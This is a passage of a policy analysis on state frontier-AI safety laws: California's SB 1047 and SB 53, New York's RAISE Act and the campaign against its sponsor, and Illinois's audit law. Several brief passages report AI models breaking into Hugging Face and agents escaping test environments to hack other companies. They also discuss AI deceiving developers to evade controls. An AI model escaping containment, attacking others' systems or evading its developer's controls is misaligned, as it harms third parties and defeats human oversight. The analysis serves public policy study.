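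*Boiler Wrecks* identifies a flaw in the bill's thresholds. The bill would have covered a model only if it exceeded both the compute threshold and the $100 million cost threshold, and computing gets cheaper every year. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, projected that the cost of training a model with 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. Once the cost fell below $100 million, the bill would not have covered such a model. The state could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but it had no power to lower the cost threshold. The largest models would have stayed covered as long as developers kept spending more than $100 million on each.

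Critics also said that a small model trained only on dangerous material could be a serious threat even if its training used far fewer than 10^26 operations. Nathan Calvin, who advised on the bill, replied that no regulation could reach such models. If he is right, that limits how much safety the bill could have provided, but it is not a reason to leave large models unregulated.

### The warnings about leaving California

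The campaign's best-known warning of departures came in OpenAI's letter, where Kwon wrote that SB 1047 would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". He also quoted Lofgren, who warned of "a real risk" that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California".

OpenAI did not say that it would leave. Kwon predicted what engineers and entrepreneurs would do, and a member of Congress raised the idea of withholding models. Kwon's letter was milder than an exit threat and did not commit OpenAI to any action if the bill passed.

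A company that incorporated in Nevada or moved its engineers to Texas would still have come under the bill if it kept its Californian customers, as Wiener pointed out in his reply to OpenAI. It could have escaped the bill by withholding its models from Californians, but it would have lost its customers in the most populous American state.

The warnings could still have been partly right. Engineers might dislike working under strict rules, and founders might choose another state out of irritation or caution, even if moving brought no legal benefit. Nobody can check, because the veto kept SB 1047 from taking effect.

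### What Newsom rejected and what he promised

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's thresholds. He wrote that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a system, and so would impose strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large one. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

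The second objection applies better to the use of AI in hospitals or courts than to catastrophic risk, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even in an ordinary chatbot.

Newsom did not mention the audits, the liability or the shutdown requirement. He didn't mention companies leaving either, but he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. That fits Lindblom's theory that officials protect investment without waiting for a threat, but a single remark is weak evidence for it.

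He also agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He promised that California would "not abandon its responsibility", and said that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that there should be "severe consequences for bad actors". He committed to working with legislators and experts on a way forward, "including legislation and regulation".

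Newsom sided with Wiener on the question that mattered most to OpenAI. He rejected the view that California had no role in regulating risks to national security, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. He could no longer justify vetoing another bill by saying that there was no problem or that only Washington should deal with it, though he could still object that the bill lacked evidence or took the wrong approach.

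### The expert report and the new bill

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The group published its findings in June 2025 in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

The group combined empirical research on AI with modelling and historical cases, including tobacco, fossil fuels and the early internet. Tobacco and oil companies knew their products were harmful long before they admitted it, which is an argument for making AI developers disclose what they know. The early internet shows how hard it is to change design choices later. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that the state should "trust but verify" by letting companies manage the risks while making sure others can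 check their claims. They recommended more transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents, but took no position on any particular bill.

California's frontier AI policy study urged early action to prevent irreversible harm, according to GovTech's *State Releases Frontier AI Policy Study Amid Looming Threat of Federal Limits*. It also called for rules that were proportionate to the risk and "not so burdensome as to curb innovation", according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. Both sides of the debate later quoted from these findings.

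Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the experts finished. At first it contained only whistleblower protections and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, according to a Senate analysis (California Legislature, 2025). The Senate passed this modest version 37–0 in May.

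Wiener expanded the bill in July, after the experts had reported. The new version required large developers to publish their safety protocols, define capability thresholds (the points at which a model's abilities become dangerous), and disclose when a model passed one. At that stage the whistleblower protection still covered contractors, according to an earlier analysis by the California Legislature.

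Most of the concessions came in the last weeks. An Assembly analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists thirteen of them, including the removal of audits, which would have begun in 2030, and the higher revenue threshold. Among the others:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, that is a fall from 2 per cent of a year's revenue to 0.2 per cent.
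- The Attorney General lost the power to change which developers the law covers. The Department of Technology will instead make recommendations to legislators each year.
- Developers must report several kinds of incident only if actual harm results.
- Risk assessments of models that a company uses internally go to the state in confidential summaries and not to the public.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.
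- Cities and counties may not pass their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. Three trade groups, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, welcomed the late changes but still opposed the bill. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, and they called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

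The trade groups also cited the governor's own experts against the bill. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against thresholds based on company size, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build a powerful model. The trade groups were right that the bill's $500 million revenue threshold went against this advice, but the change they proposed would have brought more companies under the law.

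The Assembly passed the final text 59–7 on September 12 and the Senate approved it 29–8 the next day, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### The two texts compared

The table sets the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that reached the governor, against SB 53 as he signed it.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million |
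| Safety document | Written protocol before training | Published framework, which the developer must follow |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
| Harm caused by a model | Attorney General can sue | No new liability |
| Full shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
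| State oversight | New Board of Frontier Models | No new regulator |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Public computing cluster | Planned | Planned, if the state provides money |

SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish, before or when it releases a new model, a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It can also face a penalty for breaking its own framework, so promises that used to be voluntary are now enforceable.

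That last duty could encourage a developer to promise less, since it writes its own framework and can lower its legal risk that way. The law's only safeguard is that the developer must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets no minimum standard for acceptable risk.

SB 53 may last better than SB 1047 would have in one respect. As training became cheaper, SB 1047 would have stopped covering models at the compute threshold. SB 53 uses the developer's revenue instead of training cost, and successful developers' revenue is growing.

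The reasons Newsom gave for the 2024 veto do not explain why he signed SB 53 in 2025. He had objected that the first bill covered only the largest models, but SB 53 also covers only the largest models. SB 53 dropped the first bill's provisions on audits, liability and shutdown, none of which he had objected to.

### Why the second bill became law

The legislature passed both bills easily. The Senate voted 30–9 for SB 1047 and 29–8 for SB 53, and support in the Assembly rose from 48 votes to 59. The main question is why the governor vetoed the first bill and signed the second.

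The simplest explanation is that SB 53 required much less of the companies. Even Newsom said that it "does a little, not enough", according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The companies' objections were also milder. In 2024 they warned that engineers would leave the state, but the objections legislators recorded in September 2025 concern trade secrets, deadlines and fines, and include no warning that anyone would leave. The Senate votes on SB 53 also suggest that opposition depended on how much the bill required. Nobody voted against the whistleblower version in May, but eight senators voted against the final version, which included duties for developers.

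The weaker text explains why signing the bill was politically easy, but not why Newsom wanted to sign any bill, since many weak bills also die. He had said publicly that safety protocols must be adopted, and had then appointed experts whose findings supported disclosure and incident reports. The opening section of SB 53 cites those findings as a basis for the law. Vetoing a bill built on his own experts' advice would have made his promise look insincere.

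The trade groups framed their objections as advice on how to follow the experts more closely, as Schimmelfennig's theory of rhetorical entrapment predicts. But the promise to follow the experts had little effect on the bill's content. Legislators removed the audits even though the experts favoured outside assessment.

Anthropic's support was probably less important. In its letter backing SB 53, the company praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It noted that it and other developers already followed most of the practices the bill required, but that without a law, competition could tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. Its motive was to have its rivals meet a standard that it already largely met.

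Anthropic's endorsement of the 2025 bill was useful to legislators because it contradicted the claim that no developer could accept the bill. But it came in September, after the bill had passed the Senate and several Assembly committees. The endorsement may have helped, but Anthropic had also been mildly favourable towards the 2024 bill, and that qualified support from one developer was not enough to prevent Newsom's veto.

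The threat of federal pre-emption is the hardest explanation to assess. The experts published their findings while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025. By then, according to CSIS, the federal government actively opposed state rules on frontier AI. Newsom had written in 2024 that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress failed to act, and Congress clearly had not acted. When he signed SB 53, he presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

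The possibility of a federal law also shaped the text. The state may accept a federal standard for incident reports in place of its own if the federal one is at least as strict, and the definitions should follow federal ones where that is consistent with the law's purpose. These clauses made a state law easier to tolerate for companies that wanted federal rules. But they don't show that the threat of a federal law changed Newsom's mind, since it could as easily have made him wait.

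The evidence best supports a combination of the first two explanations. Refusing a second bill would have been awkward for Newsom after the promise, and the concessions made this one easy to accept. The two effects can't be tested separately, because California never sent him a strong bill after the promise or a weak one before it.

### How much protection whistleblowers have

Whistleblowers are important to SB 53 because the law provides few other ways to check on companies. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. It must rely on press reports, tips from insiders and the Attorney General's suspicions.

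*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), published by the local news organisation San Francisco Public Press, argues that the late amendments left little of this protection. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that the law leaves out contractors, consultants, outside auditors and many ordinary employees.

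Whistleblower protection under SB 53 depends on who is reporting and what they report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee is protected when reporting a breach of the law, partly because of an older California statute. Only a "covered employee", someone responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, is protected when reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. That could include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team, depending on how broadly the term is read.

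The danger must also be large enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must take certain forms, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping human control.

Suppose a developer skips a safety test that its framework promises. An engineer outside the safety team who reports this is protected, because the company has broken the law, but SB 53 does not protect a contractor who reports the same thing. Now suppose the company follows its framework, but a safety researcher believes the model could kill or seriously injure 30 people. She is not protected if she reports this to the state, because the expected harm is too small. LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person.

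Dropping protection for contractors is especially serious because AI companies often hire outsiders to attack their models and evaluate their safety, and these people may be among the first to see a problem. SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation companies from retaliation either.

The penalties are uneven as well. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, a small sum for a large developer. A lawsuit is a bigger threat because an employee who wins can recover legal fees. Once she shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

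The trade groups thought the law went too far. They argued that California already protected employees who report illegal or unsafe conduct, and that terms such as "specific and substantial danger" were too subjective. LawAI concludes that SB 53 partly succeeds, because employees can now report many more safety problems to the authorities. On that evidence, "illusion" is too strong a word for employees who report a breach, but fair for contractors.

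### The first year of SB 53

The law took effect on January 1, 2026, but it was unclear which companies it covered. As of January 26, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Anthropic, which had supported the law, was not yet clearly covered on the public evidence. xAI's status changed when SpaceX became its parent company, because the law's revenue test includes affiliates.

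The Future of Life Institute found that companies published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, which is some evidence of compliance. However, the effect of SB 53 is hard to separate from the effects of similar laws elsewhere and pressure from customers. Publishing a framework is also the easiest duty to verify, and it is much harder to establish whether a company follows its framework when nobody is watching.

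Little of the other evidence is public. Incident reports, whistleblower reports and summaries of internal risks are all exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, must publish its first anonymised summary of them on January 1, 2027, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many incidents companies have reported or how many they should have reported.

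Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties, and the number of suits will depend partly on funding. Before the law passed, officials estimated that the Office of Emergency Services might need low millions of dollars a year, and that the Department of Justice would need at least low hundreds of thousands if it hired enforcement staff. Investigating whether a company had followed its own technical procedures could quickly use up the department's enforcement money.

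Basic decisions about how to apply the law remain open. *Trust but Verify*, which Scott Singer and colleagues published in November 2026, advises California on which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. It also calls for better information about serious incidents and a stronger system for evaluating models. Also in 2026, legislators took up audits again with two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405.

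The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a weakness in SB 53. The law treats loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. On a plain reading, neither category covers an AI system that breaks into another company's computers and injures nobody. Such a break-in might still be reportable if the system deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls and this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The law's whistleblower section uses a definition of an incident that includes some damage to property, so a safety employee may work on risks that her employer has no duty to report when they materialise.

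The month after the break-in, OpenAI, the largest developer, asked California to strengthen SB 53. It also endorsed the stricter bill in Illinois. A company preparing to escape SB 53 would have had little reason to do either, which is indirect evidence that OpenAI did not see the law as a reason to leave.

Some developers may still have shifted work out of California. A change of headquarters would be easy to see, but a company can hire its next hundred engineers or rent computing in another state without announcing why. Cheaper electricity or lower rents could also prompt such a decision, so only the company would know whether the law had influenced it.

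SB 53 is a weak test of the warnings about SB 1047 because it imposes no audits, no shutdown requirement and no new liability for harm. A company that tolerates SB 53 might still have left under the earlier bill. Leaving also became less useful as New York and Illinois passed their own laws, because a developer that gave up its Californian customers would still have had to comply in those states.

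## New York's RAISE Act and the campaign against its author

State Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn and Assembly member Alex Bores of Manhattan, who has a graduate degree in computer science, sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both chambers passed a version on June 12, 2025, that was stricter than the law California enacted that autumn, but most of the final text came from California's law. Bores then ran for Congress and lost in a primary on which AI super PACs spent more than $27 million.

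The sponsors had already made one large concession before the vote. The bill originally required large developers to hire outside auditors, but an amendment removed this requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Bores presented the remaining bill as modest. In a statement carried by MLex's *New York lawmakers announce passage of frontier AI safety bill* (2025), he said that developers had promised to keep people safe and that the bill "simply ensures that they keep their promises".

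### How a governor bargains after the vote

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had an option besides signing or vetoing the RAISE Act, which were Newsom's only choices on SB 1047. Under a procedure known as chapter amendments, the governor tells legislative leaders what she wants changed. If they agree, she signs the bill as passed, and they introduce a second bill that makes the changes. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) notes that no law requires the legislature to pass the second bill, though no legislature has broken such a deal. Hochul has used the procedure more than any earlier governor, on about one in seven of the bills sent to her.

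The RAISE Act was in this stage for most of its history. Open States records that the legislature did not deliver the bill to Hochul until December 9, 2025, six months after passing it. She signed it on December 19, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes her signature as conditional on the agreed changes. Legislators introduced those changes in January, and the second chamber passed them on March 11, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul signed them on March 27.

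This procedure suits a company that has lost in the legislature, because it now has months to persuade the governor alone instead of a majority in two chambers. The talks are private, and legislators see the results as a package they can hardly reject, since overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Culpepper expects business to win in quiet conditions like these.

Chapter amendments also let the governor avoid a public choice between accepting a bill as passed and vetoing it. Hochul could weaken the RAISE Act and still take credit for signing it. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he had to explain his decision, and he promised another bill.

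### Who wanted California's text

Hochul's opening offer matched SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She treated it as her best offer, the sponsors refused it, and the talks stalled for a time.

Hochul's stated reason, given in her approval message, was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). That was a fair complaint about the June text, which required "appropriate" safeguards and banned "unreasonable" risks without specifying how to measure either. But the replacement also leaves each developer to define an acceptable level of risk in its own framework.

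The sponsors blamed the industry. Gounardes told City & State that technology and venture capital firms had tried "to literally write their own AI safety laws for us", and his press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), claimed that large technology firms had spent millions on lobbying. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) also reports that Hochul proposed her changes after the industry lobbied. None of these accounts links a particular clause to a particular company, but the industry did get the uniformity it wanted. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group, welcomed the alignment with California as a step away from "patchwork policy". It argued publicly for consistency between states and did not warn that companies would leave New York.

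Vogel's California effect describes how a strict standard in a large market leads other places to raise their own standards. California's SB 53 instead weakened a stricter bill in New York, because it gave opponents a milder alternative that another Democratic governor had already signed. Bores said afterwards that some in the industry had tried to present SB 53 as the ceiling on AI safety.

### The two versions

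The table compares the bill that passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the text that replaced it, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026).

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
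| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some smaller models trained from them | More than 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | More than $500 million in yearly revenue, with affiliates |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger |
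| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders against a developer | Attorney General can seek them | No provision |
| Supervision | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues |
| Registration and fees | None | Registration every two years; developers pay the office's costs |
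| Start | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

The ban on releasing dangerous models was the biggest loss. It would also have covered a developer's internal use of a model, which the June text counted as deployment unless the purpose was training, testing or legal compliance. The final law counts a model as deployed only when it is made available to outsiders, and for internal use it requires confidential risk summaries, normally every three months. Without the ban and the court orders, the act gives nobody the power to stop a release on safety grounds.

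The sponsors kept their 72-hour deadline, but it now applies to fewer incidents. The June text required developers to report a model that acted without a user's request, or a critical failure of safety controls, if the event gave evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The final version copies California's narrower definition, under which loss of control generally counts only if somebody is hurt. The June text would have been in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and it would probably have covered the break-in. The final definition probably would not, for the reasons that apply to SB 53.

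The change from spending to revenue is harder to judge. City & State points out that many AI developers raise millions or billions in venture capital while earning little, and that Chinese developers also tend to have lower revenue. Under the final law, such companies must still report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the main penalties apply only to large developers. But the June text had the same flaw as SB 1047. Its fixed $100 million cost threshold would have covered fewer models as computing got cheaper.

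The sponsors did win some terms stricter than California's. Developers in New York must report incidents much sooner than SB 53 requires, and the deadline runs from when they have good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while Hochul's draft would have required them to describe only how they "approach" it. Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country". In December 2025 that was defensible on reporting and supervision, but the act, unlike SB 53, has no whistleblower protections of its own.

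The new office may be the most valuable gain, because it can write rules and add reporting duties without another legislative vote. The industry can now lobby the office as well as the legislature. The office answers to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints.

### What is in force

New York opened registration in November 2026, and large developers must register by January 1, 2027, when the main duties begin. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus any fees it owes. The office's first annual report, with anonymised information on incidents, is not due until January 2028.

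Enforcement capacity is still small. On September 21, 2026, Hochul announced the first full-time employee of the oversight office, DIGIT (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

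Hochul has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University, where 80 researchers will test AI systems independently, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*. The Paypers puts the centre's funding at $55 million and reports that it will help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. The centre restores some of the outside scrutiny that legislators removed with the audits, but the RAISE Act does not require developers to give it access to their models.

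The governor cut the bill down but now talks about strengthening it. In September, after AI agents at several developers had escaped from test environments and hacked other companies, she said the state could look into an AI kill switch. Spangler also notes that in July the governor halted construction of large data centres for a year. She probably wouldn't have done that if she mainly feared losing AI investment, though the order came seven months after the bargaining over the RAISE Act and may reflect a change in public mood.

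### The campaign against Bores

Before the act was due to take effect, Bores ran for the US House of Representatives in New York's 12th district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. His main opponent in the primary was Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that opposes strict state AI laws, spent more than $8 million to defeat Bores. Its funders include Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Public First, a network that favours AI safety rules, spent about $15 million supporting Bores.

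Lasher won on June 23, 2026, with about 39 per cent of the vote. Transformer reported 35 per cent for Bores before the count was complete, and Our Town's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”* reported 34 per cent.

Reports of the spending differ mainly in what they include. Transformer counts more than $27 million from AI super PACs. Our Town's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Dem Nomination in Crowded Race* gives the same figure for super PACs of every kind. Transformer's description fits better, because Leading the Future and Public First account for about $23 million and smaller pro-safety groups probably spent most of the remaining $4 million. Transformer reports that the pro-safety side spent well over twice as much as Leading the Future. The $27 million total seems to leave out at least $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg put toward supporting Lasher. With his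 money included, outside spending was close to even, with about $19 million for Bores and $18 million against him or for Lasher.

### Whether the money beat him

Bores lost by four or five points, so $8 million of attack advertising could have made the difference. But he was the underdog from the start. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, wanted his former aide Lasher to succeed him, and Hochul also endorsed Lasher, her former director of policy. The attacks may also have brought Bores money and attention, because they let his supporters present him as the candidate the AI industry feared. Nobody can separate these effects using a single election result.

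The result also gave the industry less than it might have hoped for. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" interested in the race. His remark suggests that the race was not simply a fight between the industry and the public. Olson's theory would not predict that the side defending a widely shared benefit could outspend a concentrated industry, but if Lasher was right, a company with its own interests backed each side.

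Bores told his supporters that regulating AI was "the fight of our time" and that the fight was just beginning. The race drew national coverage, but that may have been partly because its candidates also included a grandson of President Kennedy and George Conway, a well-known critic of President Trump. A vote share can't show whether ordinary voters came to care more about regulating AI. Lasher's speech promised to protect children, jobs and the environment, and voters can become more concerned about these without caring about incident reports.

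Leading the Future's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data analytics company, and for taking donations from its employees. The group apparently judged that Democrats in Manhattan would not turn against him for regulating AI. Such ads can remove a legislator without winning an argument about his bill, and they do little by themselves to make voters think about AI safety.

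The campaign may have been meant to warn other legislators more than to defeat Bores. Transformer compares it with the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, which spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024 and made an example of him. Brown was a Democrat in a strongly Republican state, and both he and Bores were vulnerable before the spending began. A super PAC that picks such targets can look powerful even if they would have lost anyway, and the warning deters other politicians as long as they believe it.

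There is little sign so far that the campaign deterred other politicians. Bores and Gounardes stood beside Hochul in September as she promoted their law. The Illinois legislature passed a stricter bill in May, while Leading the Future was campaigning against Bores, and the governor signed it 13 days after Bores lost. Some legislators may still have decided not to introduce bills, which would be harder to detect. Others may have feared the super PAC but been more concerned about the Hugging Face break-in in July.

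## Illinois's audit law and the developers that supported it

Illinois passed the strictest of the three state laws with the least resistance. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, is the only one that requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, a duty that legislators in California and New York removed from their bills. The Senate approved it 52–5 and the House 110–0, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups opposed it, mainly because of the audits.

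### From first text to final vote in 16 days

SB 315 began as a placeholder. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that Senate President Don Harmon filed it in January 2025 and that it sat idle from that April until May 2026. On May 11, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed an amendment that replaced its entire text with rules for frontier developers. The Senate passed the bill on May 21 and the House on May 27. The Republican leaders of both chambers joined as co-sponsors.

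The bargaining had started earlier. Capitol News Illinois describes SB 315 as the product of negotiations among stakeholders. Edly-Allen had been sponsoring a Senate version of HB 4705, a stricter bill by Representative Daniel Didech. HB 4705 would also have required companies to report safety incidents involving children and to keep a child protection plan for chatbots that minors were likely to use. She then supported SB 315, which has neither requirement. This concession isn't in the list of amendments because it came before SB 315 had any real text.

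The law firm Akerman argues that SB 315 avoided political trouble because it was narrow and dealt with risks that few people would leave unregulated. The law used disclosure and audits, a familiar method that relied on private experts instead of the state's own. It probably also helped that none of the five largest developers has its headquarters in Illinois, so legislators there had less local investment to protect than Newsom did.

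The sponsors also used status quo framing. At the signing, Didech mentioned an AI-assisted attack on a water utility and Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos to the public, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Edly-Allen said that legislators couldn't repeat the hands-off approach they had taken to social media, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

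### Duties and dates

Press accounts disagree about when the law takes effect because its duties start in different years. The final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains no general effective date. Under the state's default rule, a bill that passes before June 1 takes effect the following January 1, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) give January 1, 2027. The framework and audit duties have a separate, later start date.

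| Duty | Who must comply | Start |
|---|---|---|
| File a yearly disclosure statement and pay a share of the state's costs | Large developers | January 1, 2027 |
| Publish a report with each new model | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | January 1, 2027 |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | All frontier developers | January 1, 2027 |
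| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Large developers | January 1, 2027 |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers; large ones add an anonymous internal channel | January 1, 2027 |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | January 1, 2028 |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large developers | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after qualifying |

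National Law Review dates the model reports, incident reports and whistleblower duties to 2028 as well, but nothing in the act postpones them. During 2027 a large developer must therefore publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under its framework, although Illinois doesn't require a framework until 2028. This mismatch matters little in practice because California already requires a framework.

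The penalties match New York's, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the Attorney General can sue for them. The act uses California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Cities and counties may not regulate frontier models.

Illinois protects some whistleblowers better than California does. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act covers any employee who tells the authorities about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and it does not require a minimum number of victims, as California's SB 53 does. But the largest developers have their headquarters elsewhere, and their safety staff may not be able to rely on Illinois employment law.

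### How the audit clause changed

Edly-Allen filed four amendments. CBS News and CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* both report that the amendments were shaped by requests from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supports AI regulation. Neither links a specific change to any one of them. The agency probably wanted the fees that cover its costs, and Anthropic had the most obvious reason to want protection for trade secrets, but these are guesses.

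The audit clause changed most between the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), dated May 11, and the replacement that Edly-Allen filed on May 19. The May 19 wording became law.

| Provision | May 11 | May 19 and final act |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
| Auditor's skills | No requirement | Demonstrated competence, including experience of working with frontier safety experts |
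| Conflicts of interest | No rule | No financial interest on either side; pay can't depend on the result |
| What the auditor reports | Any breaches found | Whether the developer "substantially complied", and any material deviations |
| Access to documents | Unredacted materials as necessary | All materials reasonably necessary, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking |
| What regulators may see | The report, with cuts only where federal law requires them | The report, with cuts for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security |

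Some of these changes made the audits more credible. Under the May 11 text, for example, a developer could have hired an audit firm in which it owned shares. Other changes weakened the audits, because an auditor can now leave out breaches it considers minor, and the state may never see the full report. The act lets developers make the same redactions in the authorities' copy as in the public one, although National Law Review says the authorities receive full reports. Another clause exempts unredacted reports from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected the state to obtain some.

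The May 19 text also lets a developer satisfy the whole act by complying with a federal law that requires equivalent audits. The earlier version accepted federal compliance only for incident reports. A federal law without audits would not excuse a developer from having them in Illinois, unless Congress overrode the state law.

The other two amendments only deleted text. According to the Illinois General Assembly's records, Edly-Allen removed a ban on local rules about disclosing the use of AI to consumers on May 20, and the next day she removed a passage that excluded a model's original developer from the law when somebody unaffiliated modified the model. The second deletion matters most to companies that publish their models' weights, because without the passage the act is less clear about who must comply for a modified copy.

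### What OpenAI and Anthropic had supported before

A month before the text of SB 315 appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic were on opposite sides in Illinois. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes OpenAI's support for SB 3444. That bill would have freed a developer from liability if its model caused the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, even if the model had helped with biological or nuclear weapons. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety plan, which nobody would have enforced, and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

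Anthropic called SB 3444 a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261, which combined safety plans and incident reports with liability for serious harm to children. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has helped legislators draft liability bills, told Munis that SB 3444's approach was "pretty indefensible".

By mid-May OpenAI had endorsed SB 315 and disowned the liability protection in SB 3444. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, told the Illinois Senate that some people had mistaken the company's silence on that provision for support, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). Her explanation is hard to accept in full, because liability protection was the main thing SB 3444 offered developers, and in April an OpenAI spokesperson had said of the bill that the company supported "approaches like this", according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms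 from mass casualty liability*.

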